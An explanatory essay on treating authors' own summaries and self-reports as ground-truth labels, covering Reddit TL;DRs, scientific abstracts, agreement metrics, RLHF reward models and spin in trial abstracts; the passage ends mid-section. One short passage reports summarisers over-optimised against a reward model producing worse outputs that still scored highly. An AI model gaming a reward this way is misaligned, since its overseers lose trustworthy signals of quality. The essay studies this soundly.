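# Using Authors' Descriptions of Their Own Content as Ground Truth

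## What an author label is and what it is compared with

Researchers who train or test a language model on a task such as summarising a post or naming the emotion in it need texts with correct answers. Very often they take the answer from the person who wrote the text. For example, a scientist's abstract is treated as the correct summary of the paper, and a post is labelled sarcastic if its writer reports having been sarcastic. Such answers can differ from what a competent outsider would say after reading the same text, so the researcher has to decide which answer a model should learn to give.

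Take an invented post:

> My brother borrowed my car on Friday. He brought it back on Sunday with an empty tank and a dent in the back door, and he says the dent was there before. I told him he can have it again next weekend.

A website asks the writer for a one-line summary and for the feeling behind the post. A careful stranger answers the same two questions from the post alone.

| | The writer | A careful reader |
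|---|---|---|
| Summary | My brother is driving again. | The writer's brother returned a borrowed car with no fuel and a dent he denies causing, and the writer will lend it to him again. |
| Feeling | Relief | Annoyance |

The writer knows that the brother had a bad crash two years ago and had not driven since, but left this out of the post. Relief is therefore probably the right account of the feeling, though no reader could have found it. The writer's summary is much worse, because the same private knowledge spoiled it. It omits the tank, the dent and the denial, which are nearly everything in the post, and adds a fact that the post does not contain.

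### The terms

A gold label is the answer in a dataset that is treated as correct when training or scoring a model. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, says gold labels usually come from aggregation, in which several people label the same text and the majority answer is used. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, call that majority answer a "silver" label and keep "gold" for answers, often from experts, that stand in for the truth. The broader sense suits this subject better because it leaves open who supplied the answer.

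An author label is a gold label from the person who wrote the text or made the request. A reader label comes from someone who only read the text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, call these first-party and third-party labels.

A careful reader is a competent person with enough time, the text and its public context, but without the writer's memory or private knowledge. Labels from real readers often fall short of this standard. Li and colleagues hired labellers who had a minute or two per post and 28 categories to choose from. When their labels differ from the author's, some of the difference may come from haste, and a careful reader might have avoided it.

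### Why datasets use author labels

Researchers use authors' descriptions of their own content as labels mostly because the descriptions already exist. Scientists write abstracts and posters write summaries for their own purposes, in very large numbers, and a researcher only has to collect them. Where no label exists, asking the author for one can still be cheap. Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Label Their Own Documents*, built a system that asks chatbot users four short questions just after they send a message. In October and November 2025, it processed 928,078 messages from 22,077 users, displayed 54,977 of these surveys and collected 185,548 answers. They found the method cheaper than paying crowdworkers or an expert. Some of the team work for the company that runs the chatbot and sells product recommendations on it, so they had a stake in the result, but the number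 of answers is strong evidence that labels can be collected this way at scale.

The better reason to use an author's label is that the writer may know what nobody else can. Psychologists use the term "privileged access" for people's knowledge of their own thoughts and feelings, which others can only infer. This access also changes what an answer of "not sure" means. Ma and colleagues point out that a reader who picks it lacks information, whereas a writer who picks it has probably found that none of the labels fits.

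Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers with labelling experience, sort labelling problems by source, which helps explain this advantage. They name five sources: error, where the labeller did not follow the instructions; ambiguity, where the instructions leave the answer open; impossibility, where the text does not hold enough information; the labeller's personal values; and a mismatch between the labeller and the kind of person whose answer the project needs. A reader who has to name the car owner's feeling faces impossibility, so more training or pay would not help. Ten careful readers would probably all choose annoyance, and a project that measures quality by agreement would rate their labels highly despite the missing information.

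Asking the writer removes the impossibility but not the other problems. The car owner may click an option without reading it, or may take "summary" to mean "why I am posting this", as seems to have happened above. Ma and colleagues also concede that the wording and timing of the question affect the answer, and that people vary in how well they can tell their own emotions apart. They accept that some judgements, such as whether a statement is hate speech, need a third party.

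### Three questions behind one label

Researchers use author labels to answer three different questions: what the text says, what the writer meant or felt, and what is true of the thing described. In the car post, the text says that the brother denies causing the dent, and the writer feels relieved. The third question is whether the door was dented on Thursday, and the writer may know no more about that than a stranger does.

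A careful reader can tell what the text says roughly as well as the writer can, and sometimes better, since the writer may read into it things that are only in memory. Any reader can see that the post mentions a dent without resolving the philosophical dispute over how far a text's meaning depends on its writer's intention. But even a careful reader can only infer what the writer felt. Neither person can establish the facts about the door from the post, though a dated photograph could. Public context sometimes changes what a reader can check. A careful reader of a scientific paper can check the abstract against the results in the body, but not whether the scientists recorded their data honestly.

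*Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) shows how much the answers change when only the question changes. The researchers took 642 sentences from FactBank, a collection of news sentences whose labellers had marked whether each event happened according to the text. Those labellers were told to ignore what they knew about the world and how far they trusted the source. The researchers then recruited 177 online workers, ten for each sentence, and asked whether they thought the event did or would happen. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper reports that a company "said that its chairman resigned". The word "said" does not commit the newspaper to the claim that he resigned, since people say false things, but nearly any reader concludes that he did. All ten workers agreed on 26% of the sentences, and at least six of the ten agreed on 78%. The FactBank labels record what the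 wording commits the writer to, while the workers' labels record what readers came to believe. Neither establishes whether the event happened, which in the chairman's case would require checking with the company.

Researchers can unintentionally switch from asking what a writer felt to asking what the text expresses. Li and colleagues set out to capture writers' private states, but their form had writers select the emotions "they believed were expressed in the post". The car owner could honestly select annoyance on that form, because the post expresses annoyance, even if the owner felt relief.

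### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Studies that compare authors with readers, or models with either, use a few standard measures. Suppose 100 writers each say whether they were annoyed when they wrote a post, and one reader guesses each writer's answer.

| | Author: annoyed | Author: not annoyed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: annoyed | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Reader: not annoyed | 5 | 70 | 75 |
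| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Treat the authors' answers as gold. Precision is the share of the reader's "annoyed" verdicts that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the annoyed authors whom the reader found: 15 of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low when either is low. A reader who labeled every post as annoyed would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, but the F1 score is 0.33. When a task has many categories, researchers usually compute F1 for each one and average the results, which gives the macro-averaged F1.

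Cohen's kappa starts from plain agreement and subtracts what chance would produce. Reader and authors agree on 85 of the 100 posts. Someone who said "annoyed" 25% of the time at random, facing authors who say it 20% of the time, would match them on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65 of the posts. So

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For more than two labellers, researchers often use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa.

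An agreement score of 0.57 is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, which most studies use. Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*, a textbook page on testing search engines, treats any score under 0.67 as a dubious basis for an evaluation. According to *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a review of how medical studies measure agreement, Landis and Koch described their own cut-offs as arbitrary, so adjectives such as "moderate" are best ignored.

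Kappa also falls when one answer is rare. If only five of the 100 authors were annoyed, and the reader named five but got just one right, the reader and the authors would agree on 92 posts, more than before, but kappa would drop to 0.16. A kappa from a study of a rare emotion therefore cannot be compared directly with one from a study of a common emotion.

Precision, recall, F1 and kappa cannot show whether the author or the reader is right. If the reader's labels are treated as gold instead of the author's, precision and recall swap values, while F1 and kappa stay the same. A low score against author labels is evidence that the reader and the author disagree. Counting that disagreement as the reader's error follows from the choice of author labels as gold.

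### Asking for a view or applying a rule

How much labellers agree depends heavily on what the project asks them to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own view and keeps their differences as data, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one written rule and treats differences as faults in the labeller or the rule. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The descriptive group was asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20. The prescriptive group was asked "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines, and reached 0.78. A control group was asked the same question as the prescriptive group, with only a short definition, and reached 0.15.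 The higher agreement therefore came from the detailed guidelines, and the formal-sounding question with a short definition produced no measurable improvement.

The higher figure shows that people can follow a rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule defines hatefulness correctly. The choice of question can also change which answers people tend to give, not only how much they disagree. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which labellers judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features that broke it. Some disagreement also comes from the list of labels. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) distinguishes vague boundaries, which more precise guidance can often fix,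 from categories that were meant to be distinct but keep applying to the same texts, which call for new categories or a different way of labelling.

Author labels do not fit neatly into this scheme. They are descriptive, because posters summarise their posts without set rules and give only their own view. But dataset builders then treat the label as if it were prescriptive, as the single correct answer. This is defensible when the label records a feeling, because only the poster's feeling is in question. It is much less defensible for a summary, since another competent person could have written a different one that was just as good.

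A post usually has only one author, so researchers can't measure agreement between authors. They can instead ask the same person again later and see whether the answer holds. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported this kind of check.

### One of several possible ground truths

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that a project's "ground truth", the full set of its gold labels, is always one of several that could have been built. Researchers choose whom or what to observe, which features to record, who draws up the list of labels and who applies them. One team trained a model to sort images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When the team regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained again, it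 got 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. Högberg and colleagues conclude that a model is reliable only relative to a context, which they call situated reliability, and that researchers should build more than one ground truth and compare the results.

They also reject treating an expert labeller as an oracle, because radiologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings of the same scan. The same objection applies to treating a writer as one.

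The paper's title claims more than some of its examples support. A well-known dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and its makers labeled mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. This choice has misled users ever since about how much was known. But each of those mushrooms is either safe to eat or not, whatever its label. Terrain types, by contrast, do depend on the purpose of the map. Author labels include both kinds of case. Whether the car owner was relieved is a matter of fact, while the best summary of the post depends on who wants it and why.

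Changing the ground truth does not always change the conclusion. The Stanford textbook reports that when search engines are tested against one judge's opinions and then another's, the scores can shift considerably, but the ranking of the systems mostly stays the same. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who only needs to pick the better of two systems. It may not hold for author labels, though, because writers and readers know different things, and a system could score well against a writer's labels and badly against a reader's, or the reverse.

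## Summaries written by the people who posted or published the text

On Reddit, a website of discussion forums, people often end a long post with a summary labeled "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". In 2017 Völske, Potthast and colleagues published a collection of posts with such summaries. They treated each one as the post's reference summary, the human-written text that researchers use to train a summarization model or score its output. Sotudeh, Deilamsalehy and colleagues put the collection at nearly four million pairs of post and summary in *Curriculum-Guided Abstractive Summarization* (2023).

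The posters followed no instructions, so each decided what the "TL;DR" line was for. The owner of the dented car could have ended the post with a joke ("Brother 1, car door 0"), a question ("Am I mad to lend it to him again?"), a conclusion ("Never lend a car to family") or an actual summary. All four would be normal on Reddit, and a program that collects whatever follows "TL;DR" would store any of them as a correct summary.

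A poster knows the point of the story, so the poster's summary can be very good. Sotudeh and colleagues reprint a post about an evening that went wrong over an ex's birthday in the poster's phone calendar. The poster's summary covers the whole chain of events: the poster deleted the birthday, Google's calendar restored it, and the poster's girlfriend saw it and lost her temper. The summary of the same post generated by a model called BART included only the fact that the calendar restores deleted entries.

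But posters also forget what a reader doesn't know. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an example in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first ever date. He explains in the post that he had a girlfriend for three years but never went on dates with her. His TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which most people would take to mean that a long relationship has just ended.

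Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI filtered the data heavily before using it. They deleted nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and kept only posts that open a discussion, from forums that a general reader can follow. They also removed posts longer than 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), posts on topics such as suicide, and posts whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update", since those are follow-ups that make little sense alone. This left 287,790 posts. They then removed posts whose summaries began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", contained too much swearing, or were shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens. These summary filters removed 57% of the remaining posts, leaving 123,169. The length limits were mainly meant to allow fair comparisons later, though the team also noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor.

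### Readers' comparisons in place of posters' summaries

In 2020 researchers usually trained a summariser by imitation, adjusting the model to make the poster's own summary of each post more probable. Stiennon and colleagues began the same way but objected to stopping there, because imitation does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless change of synonym and pushes the model to copy bad summaries along with good ones. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would still write only as well as they do.

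The researchers hired labellers to compare two summaries of the same post. Some summaries were written by models and others by the people who had posted the text. Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that disappear once the reader knows the story, such as an unclear reference to three years in a relationship. The labeller then read the post and marked a preference on a nine-point scale, based mainly on how faithfully each summary would convey the post to someone who read nothing else. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

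The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people will approve of. It takes a post x and a summary y and returns a score r(x, y). The gap between two summaries' scores gives the predicted chance that a labeller prefers one to the other: 50% for equal scores, 73% for a lead of 1 and 88% for a lead of 2. Training minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

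loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

which makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, so the researchers were free to choose the zero point, and they set it at the average score of the posters' summaries.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The summariser wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the summariser to earn more of

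R = r(x, y) − β × log(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

Here p_new is the probability that the summariser now gives to the summary, and p_old is the probability that the imitation-trained version gave it. The second term penalises the summariser for drifting from that version, and β, set at 0.05, controls the size of the penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on summaries like those in its training data. When the team optimised harder against an earlier reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, until labellers tended to dislike the ones the reward model scored highly. This stage needs no reference summaries, so the team could use posts whose TL;DR lines it had thrown out. OpenAI later trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the same combination of comparisons and a reward model.

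Labellers mostly preferred summaries from models trained on labellers' comparisons to the ones the posters wrote. They chose the smaller model's summaries 61% of the time, and those of the larger model, which had 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), about 70% of the time. A third model, trained only by imitation, was ten times the size of the smaller one, but labellers preferred its summaries to the posters' only 43% of the time.

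Part of the models' advantage over the posters came from length, since the models had learned to write close to the upper limit and labellers liked the extra coverage. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each preference from which two summarisers were being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. Labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. When they rated summaries separately from 1 to 7, they gave the top score to 45% of that model's summaries and 23% of the posters'.

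This is good evidence that many posters' summaries work badly for readers who have only the post. It is little evidence of whether the posters failed at what they were trying to do, because no poster took part. The instructions listed serving the same purpose as the post as a criterion, but ranked it below essence, clarity and accuracy. The models were compared only with the posters' summaries, not with those of careful human summarisers, because the team judged it too expensive to pay people for a comparable number of high-quality summaries.

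In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) re-examined 5,000 of the comparisons to find out what labellers disliked. They used GPT-4 to split each summary into single facts and check each fact against the post. The least favoured summaries were too brief, strayed from the main subject or contained facts that the post lacked. These findings cover summaries by models as well as by posters, but the car owner's summary, "My brother is driving again", has all three faults.

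The reward models also learned the forums' habits. About two thirds of the filtered posts concerned relationships, and many posters on such forums end by asking for help. Stiennon and colleagues took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time.

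### News highlights

The team had chosen Reddit partly because a more common dataset, CNN/Daily Mail, seemed too easy. The reference summaries in CNN/Daily Mail come from "highlights", the bullet points that the two news sites publish with their articles. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred a crude alternative, the article's first three sentences, which they rated 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the highlights. The three sentences were 50% longer than the highlights, but they still scored 5.68 after a correction for length.

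The researchers suspected a mistake and checked 143 of the judgements by hand. In 20 of them, the labeller had rated the copied sentences at least three points above the highlights, compared with 7 where the highlights led by a similar margin. Of the 20 highlights that scored so much lower, 13 omitted a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article, so at least 3 did both. These were the worst cases, so the proportions do not apply to the whole dataset. Even so, the 10 highlights with added information make up 7% of the 143 checked, and excluding the 20 cases would have raised the highlights' relative score by about half a point, which is large compared with the differences between models.

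These highlights may not be author labels. Stiennon and colleagues trace them to the news sites without identifying who wrote them, and an editor, rather than the reporter, may have written many of them. The writer, whether reporter or editor, often wrote for a visitor who had just read the headline. Because the dataset leaves the headline out, a highlight that doesn't repeat it looks as if it missed the main point. In such cases the dataset's builders caused the omission, and the writer did a reasonable job for the intended reader.

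### True facts that the text does not contain

The labellers had only the article, so the 10 highlights with added information looked to them like pure invention. The researchers did not report whether the additions were true. They may well have been, because a journalist can draw on the headline, other coverage or the reporter's notes. A Reddit poster has even more to draw on, because they usually lived through the story.

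The standard way to check a summary doesn't account for this. A person or program splits the summary into single claims, looks for each one in the source text and penalizes the summary for any that are missing. A more lenient check also accepts evidence from elsewhere, such as a web search. The two checks would treat claims about the borrowed car as follows.

| Claim in the summary | In the post? | True? | Check against the post alone | Check that also searches the web |
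|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car came back with an empty tank. | Yes | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| Repairing a dented door can cost hundreds of pounds. | No | Yes | Unsupported | Supported |
| The brother had not driven since a bad crash. | No | Yes | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The brother paid for the repair. | No | No | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A web search can confirm a true addition only if the fact is public. Only the family knows about the crash, so neither check can distinguish the writer's memory of it from a fabrication.

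Marking down the summary for mentioning the crash is still right if the summary is being judged against the post. A model that summarises the post has no access to the family's history, and its readers need to know that everything in the summary comes from the post. Training a model on references full of such additions also teaches it to invent details. Stiennon and colleagues' instructions capped a summary's accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if it contained anything absent from the post, even a small, true detail. A lower score under this rule therefore does not show that the writer got the facts wrong.

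Conclusions are a milder case, since the poster may be stating something that the story implies. Sotudeh and colleagues took 200 posts from the same forum for embarrassing stories and hired five people to score three summaries of each post from 1 to 5. The poster wrote one summary, BART generated another, and the team's improved version of BART generated the third. The scorers didn't know which summary came from which source.

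| | Fluency | Informativeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 4.50 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| BART | 4.48 | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Improved model | 4.45 | 3.91 | 3.98 |

The researchers looked through the cases where their model did better than the posters and noticed that posters tended to lose marks when their TL;DR drew a conclusion the post did not state. On a forum about mistakes, the lesson learned may be what the poster wanted people to take away.

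The researchers did not report how many of these cases they found, so this is only an observation. The raters also disagreed a lot. Fleiss' kappa was 0.22 for overall quality and 0.27 for informativeness, so a single rating is almost useless, though an average over 200 posts is steadier. I would give more weight to the near tie between the posters' summaries and plain BART's than to the lead of the team's own model.

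### Human references that beat newer models

By 2023 some researchers had concluded from results like these that models had more or less solved summarisation. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (June 2026), with much stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They used 1,820 source documents from five datasets. Three raters saw each document with six unlabelled summaries, one written by a human and five by models. The raters scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six.

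People ranked the human reference above each model 66% to 90% of the time. It scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT and Claude on coherence, which the guidelines defined as organisation, grammar and ease of reading. The five models also judged the summaries, excluding their own, and favoured the human references slightly more strongly than people did.

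Few of those human references are author labels, though. In *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) produced summaries of long stretches of Chinese web novels without the novelists' involvement. Language models drafted a synopsis of each chapter, then 23 hired annotators picked out the key events and rewrote them in their own words, so the summaries are reader labels made with a machine's help. EurLexSum consists of European Union legal acts and their summaries in the Union's 24 official languages. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) describes these summaries only as human-written, but they are the official ones, so staff of the EU institutions probably wrote them.

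SciNews pairs research papers with news stories written for the public on the website Science X. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *SciNews* that the papers' authors or their institutions contribute the stories and editors revise them, though the paper also credits professional journalists. The clearest author labels are in VISTA, where the model summarises a recorded conference talk and the reference is the abstract of the scientists' own paper. *What Is That Talk About?* (2025) reports that talks in the dataset last under seven minutes on average, so an abstract can easily mention something the speaker had no time for.

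DiverseSumm groups ten news articles about one event, and its references are questions and answers rather than written summaries. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, used GPT-3.5 to produce the questions and find the articles' differing answers, which people then checked. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) likewise describes the dataset as sets of articles with one to ten questions each. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues report scores for a human summary on this dataset. They say their human references come from the original dataset releases, but this release has no written summaries. It is therefore unclear what text the raters saw, so this part of the result deserves little weight.

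They also ran a smaller test that helps compare authors' summaries with readers' summaries. They paid 81 people to write 120 new summaries, 24 per dataset, allowing up to two hours for each and no AI tools. The table gives the human lead over the average model in informativeness, for the original references and for the new summaries of the same documents.

| Dataset | Writer of the original reference | Lead of the original | Lead of the new summary |
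|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | Hired annotators, from machine drafts | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| SciNews | Scientists, institutions or journalists | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| DiverseSumm | Unclear | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| VISTA | The paper's authors | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| EurLexSum | Probably institutional staff | 0.45 | 0.51 |

The new summaries did better every time, and on faithfulness too. The researchers attribute this to contamination, because the models may have seen the old references in training, which would have raised their scores in the main test. But the models summarised the same documents in both conditions, so any such help should have raised their scores in both. A simpler explanation is that paid readers with plenty of time and detailed instructions wrote slightly better summaries than the authors and publishers had. The differences are small and each rests on 24 documents, but they are in the same direction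 as the Reddit results.

SciNews shows how much the rule about outside facts can matter. The researchers ran four automatic checkers that split each summary into claims and look for evidence both in the source and on the web. Human references outscored the models on all five datasets. When the researchers turned off web search, the human references scored 0.689 on SciNews, below the models' average of 0.741, but still led by about 0.06 on the other four datasets. The researchers attribute the drop on SciNews to background that science writers add to help the public, which is true but absent from the paper.

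That is plausible, and it fits the purpose of a news story. However, the Science X stories are on the web, so a search for evidence could return the story being tested, and no step to exclude it appears in the published method. Some of the higher score with web search on may therefore come from checking stories against themselves.

Asking raters for one overall preference cannot fully explain why people's summaries lost on Reddit but won here. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues offer that explanation for earlier studies' results, since fluency can hide thin content. But Sotudeh and colleagues scored fluency and informativeness separately, and the Reddit posters' summaries were narrowly ahead on fluency and behind on informativeness, the reverse of the 2026 pattern. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, the models' gains were also largest for coverage of the post's important points.

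The better explanation is that the human-written summaries were different. None of the five datasets contains social media posts, and most of their references come from people who were paid to write them or were writing for publication. Those references are much harder to beat than a line someone wrote quickly under a post. It is hard to explain by the models alone why weak models beat the posters while far stronger models lost to these writers.

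Source length probably also contributed. On SciNews, the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 for the shortest third of papers to 0.54 for the longest, and the Reddit posts, at 512 tokens or fewer, were far shorter than any of these papers. The raters in 2026 could also look up widely accepted general knowledge before marking a claim as wrong. This protects a science writer who explains a technical term, but a poster who mentions a family crash would be marked down under either set of rules.

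## Abstracts and short summaries written by scientists about their own papers

A scientist usually writes an abstract far more carefully than a Reddit poster writes a TL;DR, and reviewers and editors read it before publication. Summarisation researchers have long used abstracts as reference summaries. *TLDR* (Cachola, Lo and colleagues, 2020) lists two such collections, of 133,000 and 215,000 papers. But a scientist also gains more from a flattering summary than a Reddit poster does, because the abstract influences whether a journal accepts the paper and whether anyone reads the rest.

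### One-sentence summaries from authors and from reviewers

Cachola and colleagues wanted summaries much shorter than abstracts, so they built SciTLDR, a dataset of 5,411 one-sentence summaries of 3,229 computer science papers, most of them from the machine learning conference ICLR. Each paper has one summary by its own authors, who submitted it through OpenReview, a website that publishes papers with their peer reviews. The other 2,182 summaries come from those reviews and cover the 1,237 papers the team set aside for tuning and testing models.

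Reviewers often begin by summarising the paper. The team hired 28 computer science undergraduates, trained each for an hour and showed them a paper's title and the first 128 words of a review. The students did not read the paper. They rewrote the reviewer's summary as one sentence of 15 to 25 words, keeping the reviewer's wording where they could and leaving out the reviewer's verdicts. The sentences are therefore second-hand reader labels, and can be wrong because either the reviewer or the student misunderstood something.

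One paper in the dataset proposes a way to set a neural network's weights (its adjustable numbers) before training starts. The authors' summary calls the scheme "novel" and ends with the words "demonstrate its competitive performance". The reviewer-based summary ends "with experimental results on small datasets", which refers to the same experiments but mentions their small size instead of how well the method did.

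To check whether this was typical, two computer science researchers categorized the contents of one summary of each kind for each of 76 papers.

| Type of information | Authors' summaries | Reviewer-based summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Field or topic | 85.6% | 90.8% |
| Problem or motivation | 29.0% | 32.9% |
| Kind of contribution, such as a method or dataset | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Details of the method | 43.4% | 57.9% |
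| Results | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| Value, such as "novel" or "state-of-the-art" | 23.7% | 7.9% |

Authors vouched for the value of their work in 18 of the 76 summaries, compared with 6 of the reviewer-based summaries. Some of this gap comes from the instructions. The students could mention what was new about a paper but had to drop the reviewer's opinions, including praise. The 128-word limit may also have cut off some reviewers before they reached the results. The table is reasonable evidence that authors like to mention results and value, but it cannot show how much more favourably they see their papers than a careful reader would.

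SciTLDR's training set contains only the authors' summaries, so a model trained on it will tend to call papers novel, as the authors often do. For testing, Cachola and colleagues compared each model's output with every summary of the paper and kept the best score. A model could therefore score well by producing a summary similar to either the authors' or a reviewer's.

The team also emailed authors and asked them to rate summaries that two models had written of their papers, because authors can check a summary without another careful reading of the whole paper. A score of 1 meant false or misleading, 2 partially accurate and 3 mostly correct. Twenty-nine authors replied, covering 64 papers, and both models averaged 2.5. This uses authors' knowledge better than asking them to write the summary, because they were judging someone else's sentence. However, nobody else rated the same summaries,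 so it is unclear whether the authors were too lenient with errors that flattered them.

### Summaries by researchers who cite the paper

Author-written and reviewer-based summaries in SciTLDR share few words. On average, only 15.0% of the distinct words in a pair appear in both summaries, and only 0.7% of the distinct three-word sequences do. To tell whether authors see their papers very differently from readers, one also needs to know how much two readers' summaries overlap.

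The 35,626 human summaries in *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) come from the reference lists of other articles, mostly surveys of a field, whose writers sometimes add a sentence or two about a cited paper. They are therefore labels from expert readers, although Lyu and Ke's term "researcher-authored" could suggest that scientists were summarising their own papers. A few are probably author labels, because people who survey a field often cite themselves, and Lyu and Ke mention no step for removing those cases.

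Many of the 29,356 papers have several such summaries. When Lyu and Ke compared summaries of the same paper by different researchers, the average F1 score for shared words was 0.27. The 15.0% overlap in SciTLDR corresponds to an F1 score of about 0.26, since F1 = 2 × 0.15 / (1 + 0.15). The comparison is rough because the two teams counted words differently and studied different sciences. Even so, summaries by an author and a reviewer seem to share about as many words as summaries by two outsiders. The overlap is low mostly because there are many ways to summarise a paper in one sentence.

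An outsider can also know something about a paper that its authors could not have known when they wrote the abstract. One abstract in the collection describes patterns of damage in DNA from a Neanderthal, a mammoth and a cave bear. A researcher who cited the paper later wrote that these patterns "have been subsequently used as essential authentication criteria", meaning that other scientists now use them to check whether DNA is really ancient.

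Lyu and Ke then gave the abstracts to five language models, with five worked examples and the length of the human summary. In the human summaries, 46% of the words did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models, so the models stayed closer to the authors' wording. This may be only because the models saw just the abstract, while the citing researchers may well have read the whole paper. The researchers also had their own purposes, and Lyu and Ke acknowledge that some of the researchers' notes are closer to personal views or criticism than to summaries.

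### Spin in reports of clinical trials

Reports of clinical trials allow a much firmer check on what authors write. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison and measure how each group does. Before they start, they should name a primary outcome, which is the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked, such as the time until a cancer begins to grow again. Any other outcome they measure is secondary. By convention, a difference between the groups is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

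Scientists have to write abstracts even for the many trials that find no significant difference in the primary outcome. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) use "spin" for reporting that presents the treatment in such a trial as beneficial anyway or draws attention away from the nonsignificant result. Their definition applies regardless of motive, so it includes authors who sincerely believe in the treatment.

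Boutron and colleagues examined 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and selected the 72 that showed no significant difference on a clear primary outcome. This makes spin easier to identify, because a claim that the treatment worked will conflict with a result in the same article. Two people then read each article and filled in a standard form.

| Part of the article | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
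|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18.0%) |
| Results in the abstract | 27 (37.5%) |
| Conclusions in the abstract | 42 (58.3%) |
| Results in the main text | 21 (29.2%) |
| Discussion in the main text | 31 (43.1%) |
| Conclusions in the main text | 36 (50.0%) |

The figure of 58.3% applies only to trials with a nonsignificant main result, so it does not show that most trial abstracts contain spin. The lower rows show that half of the articles also had spin in their main conclusions. A reader checking an abstract needs to compare it with the numbers, because it would often agree with those conclusions even when both contain spin.

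More recent counts vary widely. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. The most common form, in 20 trials, was optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant difference "encouraging" or a "trend toward improvement". In 12 trials the authors emphasised secondary outcomes, in 6 they emphasised a subgroup of patients who had done better, and in 5 they claimed without support that two treatments were equivalent. Eleven of the 25 reports combined several forms.

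The rate of spin depends partly on the definition. *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* (2026) counts leaving out side effects as spin, which 144 of the 160 abstracts did. But the definition doesn't fully explain the high rate, because in 123 of the 160, the authors interpreted a nonsignificant primary result as a sign that the treatment worked, which would also count as spin under the narrower definition.

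### Whether spin changes clinicians' judgements

Spin would matter less if experts recognised and discounted it. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin, only two of which examined its effect on readers. In one of these, Boutron and a partly different team ran a randomised trial with 300 clinicians with research experience. Half read an abstract with spin from a real cancer trial, and half read a version that the team had rewritten to remove the spin. The clinicians did not know what the study was about, and the abstracts used names such as "treatment A" so that nobody could rely on existing opinions of a drug.

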